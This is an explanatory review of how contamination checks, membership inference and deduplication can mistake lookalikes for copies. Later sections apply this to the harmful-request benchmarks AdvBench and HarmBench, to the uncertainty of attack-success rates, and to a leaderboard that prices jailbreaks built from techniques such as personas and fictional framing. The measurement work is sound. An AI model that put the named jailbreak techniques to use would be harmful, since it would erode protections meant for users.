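Few developers let outsiders run such a search, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo 3 models. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of it, made up of a 1% random sample of the pretraining text and all the data from the later stages, in which the model learns to follow instructions. Their encoder, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, ranked second on a leading public leaderboard at the time. Embedding everything took two days on eight high-end processors, and they then compared each test item with roughly 350 million passages.

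The test items came from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries solvable by reasoning) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles about working out from clues who owns what). For the two programming benchmarks, the researchers took the passages in the top 0.1% of similarity to each item and gave 100 of them per training dataset to Gemini 3 Flash to judge. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged.

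The share of true duplicates rose steeply with cosine similarity. Across 128,408 pairs, it was below 1% for similarities under about 0.35 and climbed fastest between 0.4 and 0.7. Above 0.8 it reached 60–85%, so even among the closest pairs, 15–40% were not duplicates. These ranges are wide because so few pairs scored that high. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical threshold, but the duplicate rate there is still well below its peak. A developer who deleted everything above that threshold without consulting a judge would also delete many passages that aren't duplicates.

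The nearest passage was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP problems but only 28% of CodeForces problems, although 76% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate among their 100 nearest passages. A search limited to the nearest passage would have found only a lookalike for many CodeForces problems and wrongly marked them as clean.

The researchers inspected the nearest neighbours of ZebraLogic's test items by hand and found many exact copies and a few semantic duplicates. Most of the rest were lookalikes, puzzles of the same form but far simpler than the test items. In the α model's terms, the puzzle's form is the template, and it outweighs the difficulty, which is what the test is about. The exact copies were a real leak. At least 49.5% of the test was in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, and the model's score on the test rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The Olmo team has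 since fixed the error.

For MuSR, the highest similarity was about 0.4, and a manual check found neither duplicates nor problems of the same kind.

The judge lowers these rates when it misses duplicates and raises them when it accepts false matches. On CodeForces, it accepted as duplicates 4.3% of the pairs in which the training problem solved only part of the test problem, and none of the pairs that only shared a technique or had nothing in common. On MBPP, it accepted 5.5% of the partial matches and 4.5% of the unrelated pairs. Even an error rate of a few per cent can wrongly mark many items as contaminated when each item gets hundreds of checks and a single match is enough. These errors don't undermine the finding that every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. The 76% for CodeForces is less certain because those problems had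 only a few confirmed duplicates each, though the second judge will have removed some of the errors.

A bigger uncertainty is what should count as a duplicate. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it to a training problem that asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If every zero counts as 1 and every one as −1, the first problem turns into the second. A model that has learned to solve the second knows the method for the first, but it still has to notice the connection. People who want a programming test to measure whether a model can notice such connections would call the pair a false match.

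In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same underlying algorithm. Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs were restatements or paraphrases in the same language. The finding that 76% of CodeForces is contaminated therefore depends on Spiesberger and colleagues' broad definition of a duplicate.

### Training on neighbours that are not duplicates

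Researchers can settle whether a lookalike matters by training a model on it and seeing whether the test score goes up. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, wrote semantic duplicates of the items in one half and trained Olmo 3 on the duplicates. For MuSR, they kept the logic of each mystery and generated a new story around it. In separate runs, they trained the model on the passages from its own training data that were closest to the test items but weren't duplicates. The table gives accuracy on items whose duplicates the model had not been trained on.

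| Benchmark | No extra training | After semantic duplicates of other items | After close neighbours that are not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 86.0–87.9% | 65.3–68.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 22.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 53.6% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised the score by about 20 points, as much as exact copies did, while the close neighbours barely changed it. The neighbours gave no substantial gain on any benchmark, and they lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic by 14 points. A high cosine similarity therefore does not by itself show that a passage has inflated a score. Developers may gain nothing by deleting such passages, and auditors who count them as contamination will overstate the problem.

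The experiment provides less evidence about whether duplicates differ from equally close lookalikes. Nearly all of the contrast comes from MuSR, whose nearest passages in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4. MBPP had much closer neighbours, but the gap between training on duplicates and training on neighbours was 4.8 points, about the size of its standard error. On ZebraLogic, even the true semantic duplicates didn't help. The answers in the training data also mattered. The gain from the MuSR duplicates fell from about 20 points to about 16 when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, rather than Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions.

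Olmo 3 improved as much on the unseen half of MuSR as on the half whose duplicates it had trained on. The same procedure generated all the mysteries, so a model that learns to solve some of them gets better at the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain did not carry over to TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles. This is weak evidence that the generalization is shallow, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective with or without the extra training.

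The researchers also tested a realistic rate of duplication. In the MBPP search, 40% of the top 0.1% of passages were duplicates, or about 4 training examples in every 10,000 for each test item. The researchers mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained on clean data. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

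### What the standard filters leave behind

If a few semantic duplicates can raise a score that much, missing them is at least as serious as flagging lookalikes. Spiesberger and colleagues tested published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs their search had confirmed. The best method, OpenAI's check for GPT-4, which looks for shared 50-character strings, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. The 13-gram check for GPT-3 removed 6.1%, Olmo 3's own pipeline 5.8% and the pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5 0.8%. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

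The filters look worse than they are, partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the corpus, which may have removed the easiest copies. Also, no word filter could be expected to link two differently worded problems because the same algorithm solves both. But 15.3% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs were essentially word-for-word restatements, and the filters together removed fewer pairs than that. Embeddings alone don't solve the problem either. A filter that embedded the programs with an encoder for computer code and deleted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8 caught 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates.

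In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a search engine whose method falls between exact string matching and whole-passage comparison. It looks for a phrase in its original word order but accepts similar words and small insertions and deletions. The researchers split each test item into overlapping runs of ten tokens and flagged the item if at least 80% of the runs had a close match in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

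Exact matching flagged 338 of the 2,564 test items, and the softer search flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be genuine matches and 7 to be false, a precision of 81%. Of the 29, 18 were near-verbatim versions of the test item, with differences such as an added comma. The other 11 were what the researchers call template leakage, the same problem with different numbers. For example, one test question was to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contained the same question with 139 and 19, followed by a solution.

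Whether those 11 belong with the genuine cases depends on what the contamination check is for. They are duplicates by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, because a model that has learned the worked solution can solve the test item. Someone who wants to know whether a model has memorised particular answers would count only the 18, and precision would drop to 50%. The softer search also compares word by word, so unlike embeddings of whole passages, it can't match "U.S." with "United States", let alone two different descriptions of one task.

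### Security questions and chest X-rays

Lookalikes are most common in specialised fields, where all the texts or images have a lot in common. Weerawardhena and colleagues compared cybersecurity tests and several general tests with public chatbot training datasets. They retrieved matches by cosine similarity and had an LLM judge check some of them. The table shows the share of each test's items that each method matched.

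| Test and training dataset | Shared 8-grams | Embedding similarity | Confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-500 (security) in Tülu 3 | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| CyberMetric-500 (security) in Alpaca | 0% | 33.2% | 2.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) in OpenOrca | 0.1% | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| CTIBench-RCM (security) in Primus-Reasoning | 78.8% | 91.5% | 74.9% |

The last row checks the method against a known leak, because the developers of Primus-Reasoning built it from CTIBench questions. All three columns show that leak. In the other rows, the embeddings indicate widespread contamination, but the judge confirms almost none of it. The gap overstates the number of false matches, since the judge checked only a subset of the pairs. Still, a researcher who reported the embedding column alone would have concluded that a general-purpose dataset contaminated a third of a security test.

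The Cisco team blames shared terminology, the narrow range of public security texts, and encoders trained on too little security writing to make fine distinctions. In one of its examples, a test question about the security risk of comparing two strings with "==" matched a request to explain how "==" differs from "===" in JavaScript. The row for GSM8K suggests that vocabulary is only part of the explanation, because school maths problems have little specialist terminology but follow a common form.

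To reduce false matches, the team raised its similarity threshold to 0.80. It had examined pairs at different levels of similarity and found that many between 0.75 and 0.80 matched a test item with general security discussion unrelated to it. It also set an upper limit of 0.95 and left pairs above that to the exact-match check. Choosing the threshold by inspecting pairs has the advantage of fitting it to the field in question, but someone else reading the same pairs might have chosen another number.

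*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) examines whether images from medical benchmarks appeared among 1.85 million figures from published medical articles, a common source of training data for models that read both images and text. To set the threshold for a match, the researchers drew 5,000 of those figures at random and measured how far each was from its nearest neighbour in the rest of the collection. They chose the distance that only 1% of the figures fell below. A match therefore required a cosine similarity of at least 0.982 with one encoder and 0.985 with the other.

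Even a similarity cut-off as high as 0.98 can flag images that are not copies. In SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, it flagged 19.8% of the images with one encoder and 4.2% with the other. The researchers looked at all 20 images that either encoder had flagged. One might have been a true duplicate. The other 19 matched images that showed the same view, such as a frontal chest X-ray, but of a different patient, with different anatomy and a different date. Some figures were the nearest neighbour of two SLAKE images, which would be odd if each flag marked a copy.

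The rule holds false matches to about 1% only for images that resemble the calibration sample. That sample contained all kinds of medical figures, and chest X-rays resemble each other far more than randomly paired figures do. The same threshold flagged none of 2,000 paintings. On VQA-RAD, a second set of medical scans from a different source, it flagged 0.9% of the images with one encoder and 4.9% with the other, so the rule does not guarantee a 1% rate even within medicine.

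The flags on SLAKE carried some information, because its images evidently come from much the same sources as the published figures, more so than those of VQA-RAD. But the overlap gave the models no measurable advantage. Xu and Wu's team compared the probability each model gave to the correct answers for flagged and unflagged images. The differences were small, went in both directions and were no larger than the noise between models. This agrees with the Olmo 3 control, which also suggests that close neighbours that aren't duplicates don't help.

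### Guessing from a model's behaviour

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search it directly. Researchers can instead try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, which is called membership inference. The main clue is that models tend to predict the words of a text slightly better if they have trained on it. A detector turns this into a score and labels texts above a threshold as members of the training data. Researchers often grade detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

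To test a detector, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). WikiMIA, a widely used 2023 benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that the two sets can be told apart without consulting a model. They extracted the latest date in each text and guessed that the text was a member if that date was before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this method found 52.3% of the members, while the best published detector had found 43.2%. A simple classifier that considered only which words a text contained found 94.7%.

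Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined, without looking at a model. The margin was tiny on some (an AUC of 79.9% against 79.6%) and large on others. Even a carefully designed dataset, which compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, contained traces of the date. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting label from a conference whose deadline fell in March.

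These results show that we can't tell from a high score on such a dataset whether a detector recognises training data or old texts. The way the researchers collected the texts tied the date, a nuisance feature, to the right answer. However, the results don't prove that the published detectors relied on dates.

The problem has persisted where researchers lack good alternatives. *WikiMIA-24*, an update of WikiMIA, uses a new cut-off date but the same collection method. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that WikiMIA-24 probably has the same flaw, but uses it because hardly any other benchmark works for closed models such as OpenAI's.

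Researchers have since built cleaner tests for open models. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that developers shuffle the training data before they start. If they save a copy of the model partway through, the texts used before that point (members) differ only by chance from the texts used after it (non-members). Classifiers given only the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split. Six published detectors, applied to five sizes of the open model Pythia, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. Wang and colleagues note that a method that needs far more compute, because it involves training many reference models, has succeeded on pretraining data.

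They also describe how removing near-copies from only the training data or only the comparison set can create a new artifact, because the two groups then contain different amounts of repetition. In one such case, a classifier given only the words separated the groups with an AUC of 0.86.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members to non-members in vocabulary and length and, where possible, in date and quality. A word-based classifier then did no better than chance on any of nine types of text. The best of 18 detectors, one of the oldest and simplest, averaged an AUC of 0.68. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it.

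That average combines very different results for different types of text. The better detectors averaged 0.86 on problems from purpose-built maths datasets and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K, with the largest Olmo models, they came close to 1. Membership inference can therefore work well on at least one kind of test question, even after the obvious artifacts are gone. Maths pages from the web were hardly easier to detect than other text, so the subject doesn't explain the difference. The number of times each problem appeared in training doesn't explain it either.

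When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. On maths pages from the web, the mismatch raised one detector's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the compression method's by 0.31. An uncontrolled difference between the groups can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

When exact matching is impossible, a blind comparison can serve as a control. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same detector on the model being tested and on a second model that never trained on any of the suspect data. Anything the detector finds in the second model must come from differences between the datasets, so only accuracy above that level counts as evidence that the tested model trained on the suspect data.

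The medical study listed the 25 SLAKE questions that were most suspiciously easy for each model. The lists for two models, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, were identical, although the overlap expected by chance was less than one question. The researchers at first interpreted this as evidence of shared training data. Then they added BLIP-2 as a control, a general model with no documented training on medical questions, and it showed the same pattern. They withdrew that interpretation and now advise against using the method without an outside comparison.

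A different detector passed the control on one benchmark but not on another. It tests whether a model predicts a benchmark better in its published order than in a shuffled one, which would suggest that the model had trained on the file itself. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, all five medical and general models showed the effect, and the control model, BLIP-2, did not. On PathVQA, both LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 showed it, probably because that benchmark lists questions about the same slide together.

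Subtracting a baseline adds uncertainty, because the baseline is itself an estimate. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal activations to separate suspect test items from clean ones, then subtracted the separation that surface differences alone could explain. Across different random splits, the estimated correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the significance test allowed for. Accounting for this uncertainty raised the p-value of the only result that had looked significant from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion about whether the models had trained on the test items.

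## When do duplicate checks treat different items as copies?

Contamination detection compares a test with a model's training data, while deduplication compares the items in one collection with each other and keeps one from each set of copies. A developer can tolerate many false and missed matches in a web corpus of billions of pages. But a safety benchmark may have only a few hundred prompts, and the number of distinct ones limits how precisely it can measure an attack success rate.

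### Overlap of word sequences

*SEDD* (2025) describes MinHash, combined with a hashing step that groups similar documents, as a standard way to find approximate duplicates. The method estimates how many word sequences two documents share without comparing the full texts. *FOLD* (2026) breaks it into four steps, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which built multilingual training datasets, gives a set of parameter values for it.

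The program first cuts every document into overlapping runs of five words. It measures the overlap between two documents by their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs found in both divided by the number of different runs found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The cat email and the lease email have eleven runs each. Their shared opening of nine words contains five runs, so J is 5/17, or about 0.29.

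The second step compresses each document into a short signature. A hash function assigns every run a fixed but random-looking number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two recorded numbers match only if the run that has it is in both documents, so the chance of a match is J. The program repeats this with 112 different hash functions to give each document a signature of 112 numbers, then estimates J as the share of positions where two signatures match.

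The third step avoids comparing every signature with every other. The program splits each signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on at least one whole band. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

which is 5% for a J of 0.5, 56% for 0.7 and 92% for 0.8. For the two emails it is below 0.1%. In the last step, the program checks the estimated similarity of the remaining pairs and treats those at 0.8 or above as duplicates.

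MinHash therefore keeps both emails, despite their shared template. To reach a J of 0.8, two texts of equal length must share about 89% of their runs, and changing a single word in the middle of a text breaks five runs. Long templates are more likely to cause false matches. Two prompts that open with the same 60 words of instructions and end in five different words have a J of 56/66, or 0.85, so MinHash would delete one of them regardless of what those last words mean. It would never match the cat email with the flat-owner question, because they share no runs.

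### Closeness of embeddings

SemDeDup, a method by Abbas and colleagues, embeds every item with a pre-trained model and sorts the embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around centres. Within each cluster, it computes the cosine similarity of every pair and marks pairs above a threshold as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre. Clustering makes the method feasible by reducing the number of comparisons. For 440 million images from LAION, a public dataset of web images and captions, using 50,000 clusters cut that number from about 190,000 trillion to under 5 trillion. However, SemDeDup misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

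The similarity threshold determines what counts as a duplicate. At the strictest settings, Abbas and colleagues found images that look the same to a person. Slightly looser settings also matched different crops and colour versions of one picture, such as a product photo used by several online shops. Still looser settings matched different photographs of similar objects or scenes, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. The researchers call these pairs redundant rather than duplicate.

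They tested the method by training image models on the remaining images. Deleting 37% of the images did not lower accuracy on a standard recognition test, and deleting half lowered it by less than half a percentage point. Deleting images at random lowered it much more. This shows that the models could do without the deleted images, but not that those images were copies. A model may learn little from a second photo of a golden retriever in a park, even if it shows a different dog.

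Developers choose very different thresholds even for the same encoder. *Fine-T2I* used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with a threshold of 0.80. *ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) used it at the equivalent of 0.85 on web pages about manufacturing, after a round of MinHash. The two steps removed about 80% of the pages, and the model trained on the rest did slightly better than one trained on all of them. The example settings in NVIDIA's documentation for its deduplication software use this encoder with a threshold of 0.99.

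### Chains of near pairs

Both methods produce matching pairs, which the developer then has to group. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* puts all documents connected by a chain of matches into one cluster and keeps only the first document in each cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same cluster, even if A and C are not alike.

Suppose six embeddings lie in a fan, each 18 degrees from the next. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.951, so a cut-off of 0.95 links all six into one cluster. A program that keeps only the first will delete the last, even though the two are 90 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0. A web page saved ten times while its owner gradually rewrote it could form such a chain.

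A developer can prevent this by deleting an item only if it directly matches one that stays. The result then depends on which items the program considers first.

### How often a high cosine is wrong

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, measured the errors of embedding-based deduplication on web text. They were building a training corpus at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, and had already used MinHash to reduce it from 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion. The remaining documents included large families of pages with the same template but different values, such as tax calculators for different places or reference sheets for different colours. MinHash had missed these pages because the changing values broke up the word sequences it compares.

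The researchers had GPT-4o label pairs of documents at each level of similarity and chose the best of four encoders, embeddinggemma-300m. The table shows its results. One rejected encoder, jina-v3, was so sensitive to shared openings that over 40% of its high-similarity matches were wrong.

| Cosine similarity | Wrong matches, single pair | Points per match | Wrong matches after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
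| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 8 | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 7 | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 6 | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 5 | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 4 | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 3 | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 2 | 44.4% |

Li and colleagues call these percentages false-positive rates but do not define the term. The percentages appear to be the share of matched pairs that are not duplicates, rather than the share of distinct pairs that the method wrongly matches. If so, more than a third of the pairs with a cosine above 0.99 were false matches. MinHash had probably already removed the true copies that were easiest to detect, which would make the remaining pairs harder to classify than those in an unfiltered corpus.

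The voting remedy requires more than one match to delete a document. Each match adds the points in the table, and the program deletes a document once it has 10 points. Two matches above 0.99 are enough, as are five between 0.90 and 0.92. A deletion is wrong only if all its matches are wrong, so if the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong deletion is the product of the matches' error rates.

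Li and colleagues present the last column as an empirical result, but two of its entries are exactly what this multiplication gives. Five matches at 85.0% give 0.85⁵, or 44.37%, and two at 54.5% give 0.545², or 29.70%. In the other five rows, 10 is not a multiple of the points per match, and using a whole number of matches gives lower rates than those in the table. For example, two matches at 37.5% give 14.1%, but the table lists 28.0%. A fractional exponent, equal to 10 divided by the points per match, gives results within two percentage points of all five entries. For the top row, 0.375 to the power 1.25 is 29.3%. No document can have 1.25 matches, so the pattern suggests that the researchers calculated the improvement from a formula that assumes independent errors instead of checking a sample of deleted documents.

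Shared templates make that assumption doubtful. If the encoder wrongly matches one tax page to another because they share a template, it will probably match that page to hundreds of others too, so the template alone can give a page its 10 points. Voting should work better against isolated errors. It also misses some real copies. A page with just one near-perfect copy gets 8 points and stays, unless both pages are in the same processing batch, where a stricter one-match rule applies.

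The team aimed partly to protect technical documents, which resemble each other because they use the same terminology. But the semantic step reduced the share of science and engineering documents from 25.1% to 19.5%. Based on the full document counts, it removed more than a third of the technical documents and about 13% of the rest. Technical documents may contain more real duplicates, and models trained without the semantic step did worse on benchmarks. However, false matches caused by shared terminology could also explain the drop.

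Whether the tax pages are duplicates depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues treat them as equivalent because a model learns little from the thousandth page built on the same template. But each page states a different fact, so they are not duplicates for someone who wants the model to know the tax rate in a particular place.

### Do embeddings avoid the template problem?

*Fine-T2I* used embeddings rather than MinHash to find duplicate image prompts because it expected MinHash to delete prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. The embedding method reduced 44.8 million prompts to 5.56 million.

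The argument is right about long templates, as the example with 60 shared words showed. But when prompts are short and their details are scattered throughout, MinHash at typical settings is more likely to keep both. The CuraWeb team found the same with whole web pages, where embeddings matched the templated pages and MinHash did not, the reverse of the concern raised in *Fine-T2I*.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy scored their three stories with the encoder that *Fine-T2I* used, so the scores directly test *Fine-T2I*'s rule. The story in which Alejandro feeds the injured bird scored above 0.80 with the one in which he eats it, and well below 0.80 with its own paraphrase. The rule would therefore treat the two different stories as copies, and the first story and its paraphrase as distinct.

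This example shows that switching to embeddings doesn't remove the problem, though one example isn't enough to estimate how many of the 39 million deleted prompts were false matches. MinHash compares only wording, so a developer can work out in advance how much wording two prompts must share to be marked as duplicates. With embeddings, the developer has to read a sample of the deleted pairs to find false matches.

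### Identical text and shared structure

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished between different kinds of sameness instead of choosing one. They drew on 11 public sources to collect malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an AI agent. The total depended on the counting rule.

| Two skills count as one if they have | Number of skills |
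|---|---|
| (no merging) | 8,414 |
| identical bytes | 7,562 |
| identical text after tidying line endings and blank space | 7,539 |
| a similar structure | 4,588 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced names, web addresses, file paths and similar details with placeholders but kept words that describe what a skill does, such as reading files or sending data. Without using embeddings, they then combined five measures of overlap, with the most weight on shared three-word runs, and linked pairs that scored at least 0.68. Two of the sources had no text in common, yet 26 structural families included skills from both, covering 42% of one source and 63% of the other.

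The families are connected clusters, so two members may be linked only through a chain of other members. An audit flagged 15 of the 4,588 families (0.3%) for possible chaining, including the largest, which has 146 members. In a separate check, a language model that didn't know how the skills had been grouped judged 72 pairs from within families and found that the two skills in each pair shared a template. The check included no pairs from different families, so it could not reveal missed matches.

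The smallest count is not necessarily the best one. Wang and colleagues warn that two skills with the same structure aren't necessarily the same attack, since they can do different damage. They use the families to keep close relatives of training examples out of the test set, where such relatives might make a detector look better than it is.

On a random split, the best text classifier scored 0.932 on a measure that balances performance on malicious and harmless skills, where 1 is perfect. Keeping each malicious family on one side of the split lowered the score only to 0.916. Holding out whole sources lowered it to 0.665, mainly because the classifier then flagged 62% of harmless skills as malicious. Merging by structure had reduced the count by 39%, but shared structure explained very little of the classifier's success on the random split, which depended far more on what it had learned about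 each source's habits.

### How many requests does AdvBench contain?

AdvBench is a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests that many studies use to measure attack success rates. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) searched it for duplicates using the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They called a prompt duplicated if its cosine similarity to another prompt reached a threshold, and unique otherwise.

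At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the prompts counted as duplicates, and at 0.99 over 11% still did. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of 520 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For their experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of duplicates at 0.90, which left 207 prompts.

The share of unique prompts understates the share of distinct requests, because a group of duplicates still contains at least one request. If the 45% of prompts duplicated at a threshold of 0.95 were all in pairs, deleting one of each pair would still leave about 400 prompts. The 207 figure is more useful, though it depends on the threshold. Developers use thresholds from 0.80 to 0.99 with this encoder, and raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.99 reduces the duplicated share of AdvBench from 89% to 11%.

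Many AdvBench prompts open with the same words, which the researchers knew could raise the similarity scores. This partly determined their choice of encoder, because shared openings can make every pair look similar in encoders with a strong common direction. Ren and colleagues' measurements support the choice, since this encoder had the weakest common direction of those they tested. But wording that two particular prompts share can still raise their score, as the Alejandro stories showed with the same encoder. In the α model, if a shared opening accounts for 60% of the embedding, two requests with a content similarity of 0.75 will score 0.90 and count as duplicates.

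Each GSM8K problem describes a different situation, with different people and objects, so GSM8K repeats both wording and content less than AdvBench does. Comparing the two therefore can't show how much of the duplication comes from shared openings. A proper control would combine AdvBench's openings with varied content.

Sampling also favours GSM8K, which has about 8,500 problems in full. If every problem had one near-copy, only about 6% of the problems in a random sample of 520 would appear alongside their copy. AdvBench, by contrast, was tested whole. Golchin and Wetter had a sound reason to match the sizes, since larger sets offer more chances for a match, but the sample can't show how repetitive GSM8K is as a whole.

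HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, is a closer comparison. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of its 200 prompts were flagged as duplicates, and at 0.90 none were. Harmful subject matter alone therefore doesn't push most pairs above the threshold. AdvBench has 520 prompts and so has far more pairs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. AdvBench seems unusually repetitive in wording, content or both.

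To test whether stock openings make different AdvBench requests look like duplicates, someone could remove the openings and count again, or put the same openings in front of harmless requests on unrelated subjects and see how many pairs still reach a similarity of 0.90. Golchin and Wetter used neither control. The requests within each of their printed example groups are much the same, so part of the duplication is real. Their count of 207 distinct requests may be too low if shared openings merged different requests, or too high if the encoder missed paraphrases.

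### What repeated prompts do to the margin of error

Repetition matters most when researchers treat a benchmark as a sample of all the harmful requests people might make. We learn less about a model from two versions of one request than from two unrelated requests, because the model will probably respond to both versions in the same way.

Suppose a benchmark has n prompts in groups of m, and each attack succeeds with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same group, and suppose that different groups are independent. One outcome has a variance of p(1 − p). Each prompt also has m − 1 relatives, and each relative adds ρ times as much again. The variance of the measured attack success rate is therefore

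p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n

Independent prompts would give p(1 − p)/n, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 500 prompts in groups of five with a ρ of 0.8, the bracketed term is 4.2 and the effective sample size is about 119. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n_eff). Around an attack success rate of 10%, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if the prompts were independent. The table shows how the margin changes with ρ.

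| Correlation of outcomes within a group | Effective sample size | 95% margin around 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.2 | 278 | ±3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 167 | ±4.6 points |
| 0.8 | 119 | ±5.4 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±5.9 points |

If a second model had a rate of 14% on the same benchmark, a researcher who assumed the 500 prompts were independent would be much more confident in the difference than the data justify at a ρ of 0.8.

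AdvBench's 520 prompts fall into 207 groups, an average of 2.5 per group. If the groups were equal in size and ρ were 0.8, the effective sample size would be about 235, and the margin of error around a 10% rate would grow from 2.6 points to 3.8. Unequal groups would widen the margin further. The *FUSE* estimate of 162 effective questions out of 200 is the special case where ρ is 1, so a repeated question adds no information.

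Cosine similarity doesn't measure ρ, the correlation between outcomes within a group. If ρ is 0.8, an attack that succeeds on one prompt has an 82% chance of succeeding on another in the same group, compared with 10% for an unrelated prompt. A cosine of 0.8 doesn't imply this. Two requests that open with "Write a tutorial on how to" may have a very high cosine, yet the model may answer the one about picking a lock and refuse the one about building a bomb. Using the cosine as ρ would then understate the effective sample size and make the margin of error too wide. Prompts with a low cosine can also have correlated outcomes, for example if a model refuses every request containing the word "hack".

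Researchers can estimate ρ from the verdicts themselves by checking whether outcomes vary less within groups than between them. How often two prompts in a group get the same verdict is a poor measure of ρ, because even unrelated prompts often agree. At an attack success rate of 10%, unrelated prompts agree 82% of the time, mostly because the attack fails on both. A ρ of 0.8 raises agreement only to 96%. The estimate applies only to the model and attack tested, since outcomes for another model may vary more within the same group.

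Repeated requests can shift the attack success rate as well as widen its margin of error, if they are easier or harder to refuse than the others. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts are versions of one request that the model always refuses, and attacks succeed on 10 of the other 80. The attack success rate is 10%, but counting the repeated request once raises it to 10 out of 81, or 12.3%. Smaller samples have the same problem. Golchin and Wetter point out that studies using only part of AdvBench may draw several prompts from one group.

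### Removing what every candidate shares

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) deals with a shared template before measuring overlap. The leaderboard, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on most requests in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. Each candidate jailbreak combines techniques from a set of 67, such as giving the model a persona or hiding the request in a fictional document. Ten successful candidates may exploit ten different weaknesses or the same one with small variations, and the cost estimate has to account for the difference.

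Timm and colleagues list the techniques in each candidate, discard any that all candidates share, and calculate the Jaccard similarity of the rest. Suppose every candidate has the same persona, output format and follow-up question, but one also has a fictional document and another a piece of code. Those two candidates share three of five techniques, so discarding the three common ones lowers their similarity from 0.6 to 0.

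The similarities go into a table R, with one row and one column per candidate. Each candidate also has a weight w, its estimated chance of passing both a quick screening and a longer confirmation test. The effective number of successful candidates is

N_eff = (Σ w)² / (wᵀ R w)

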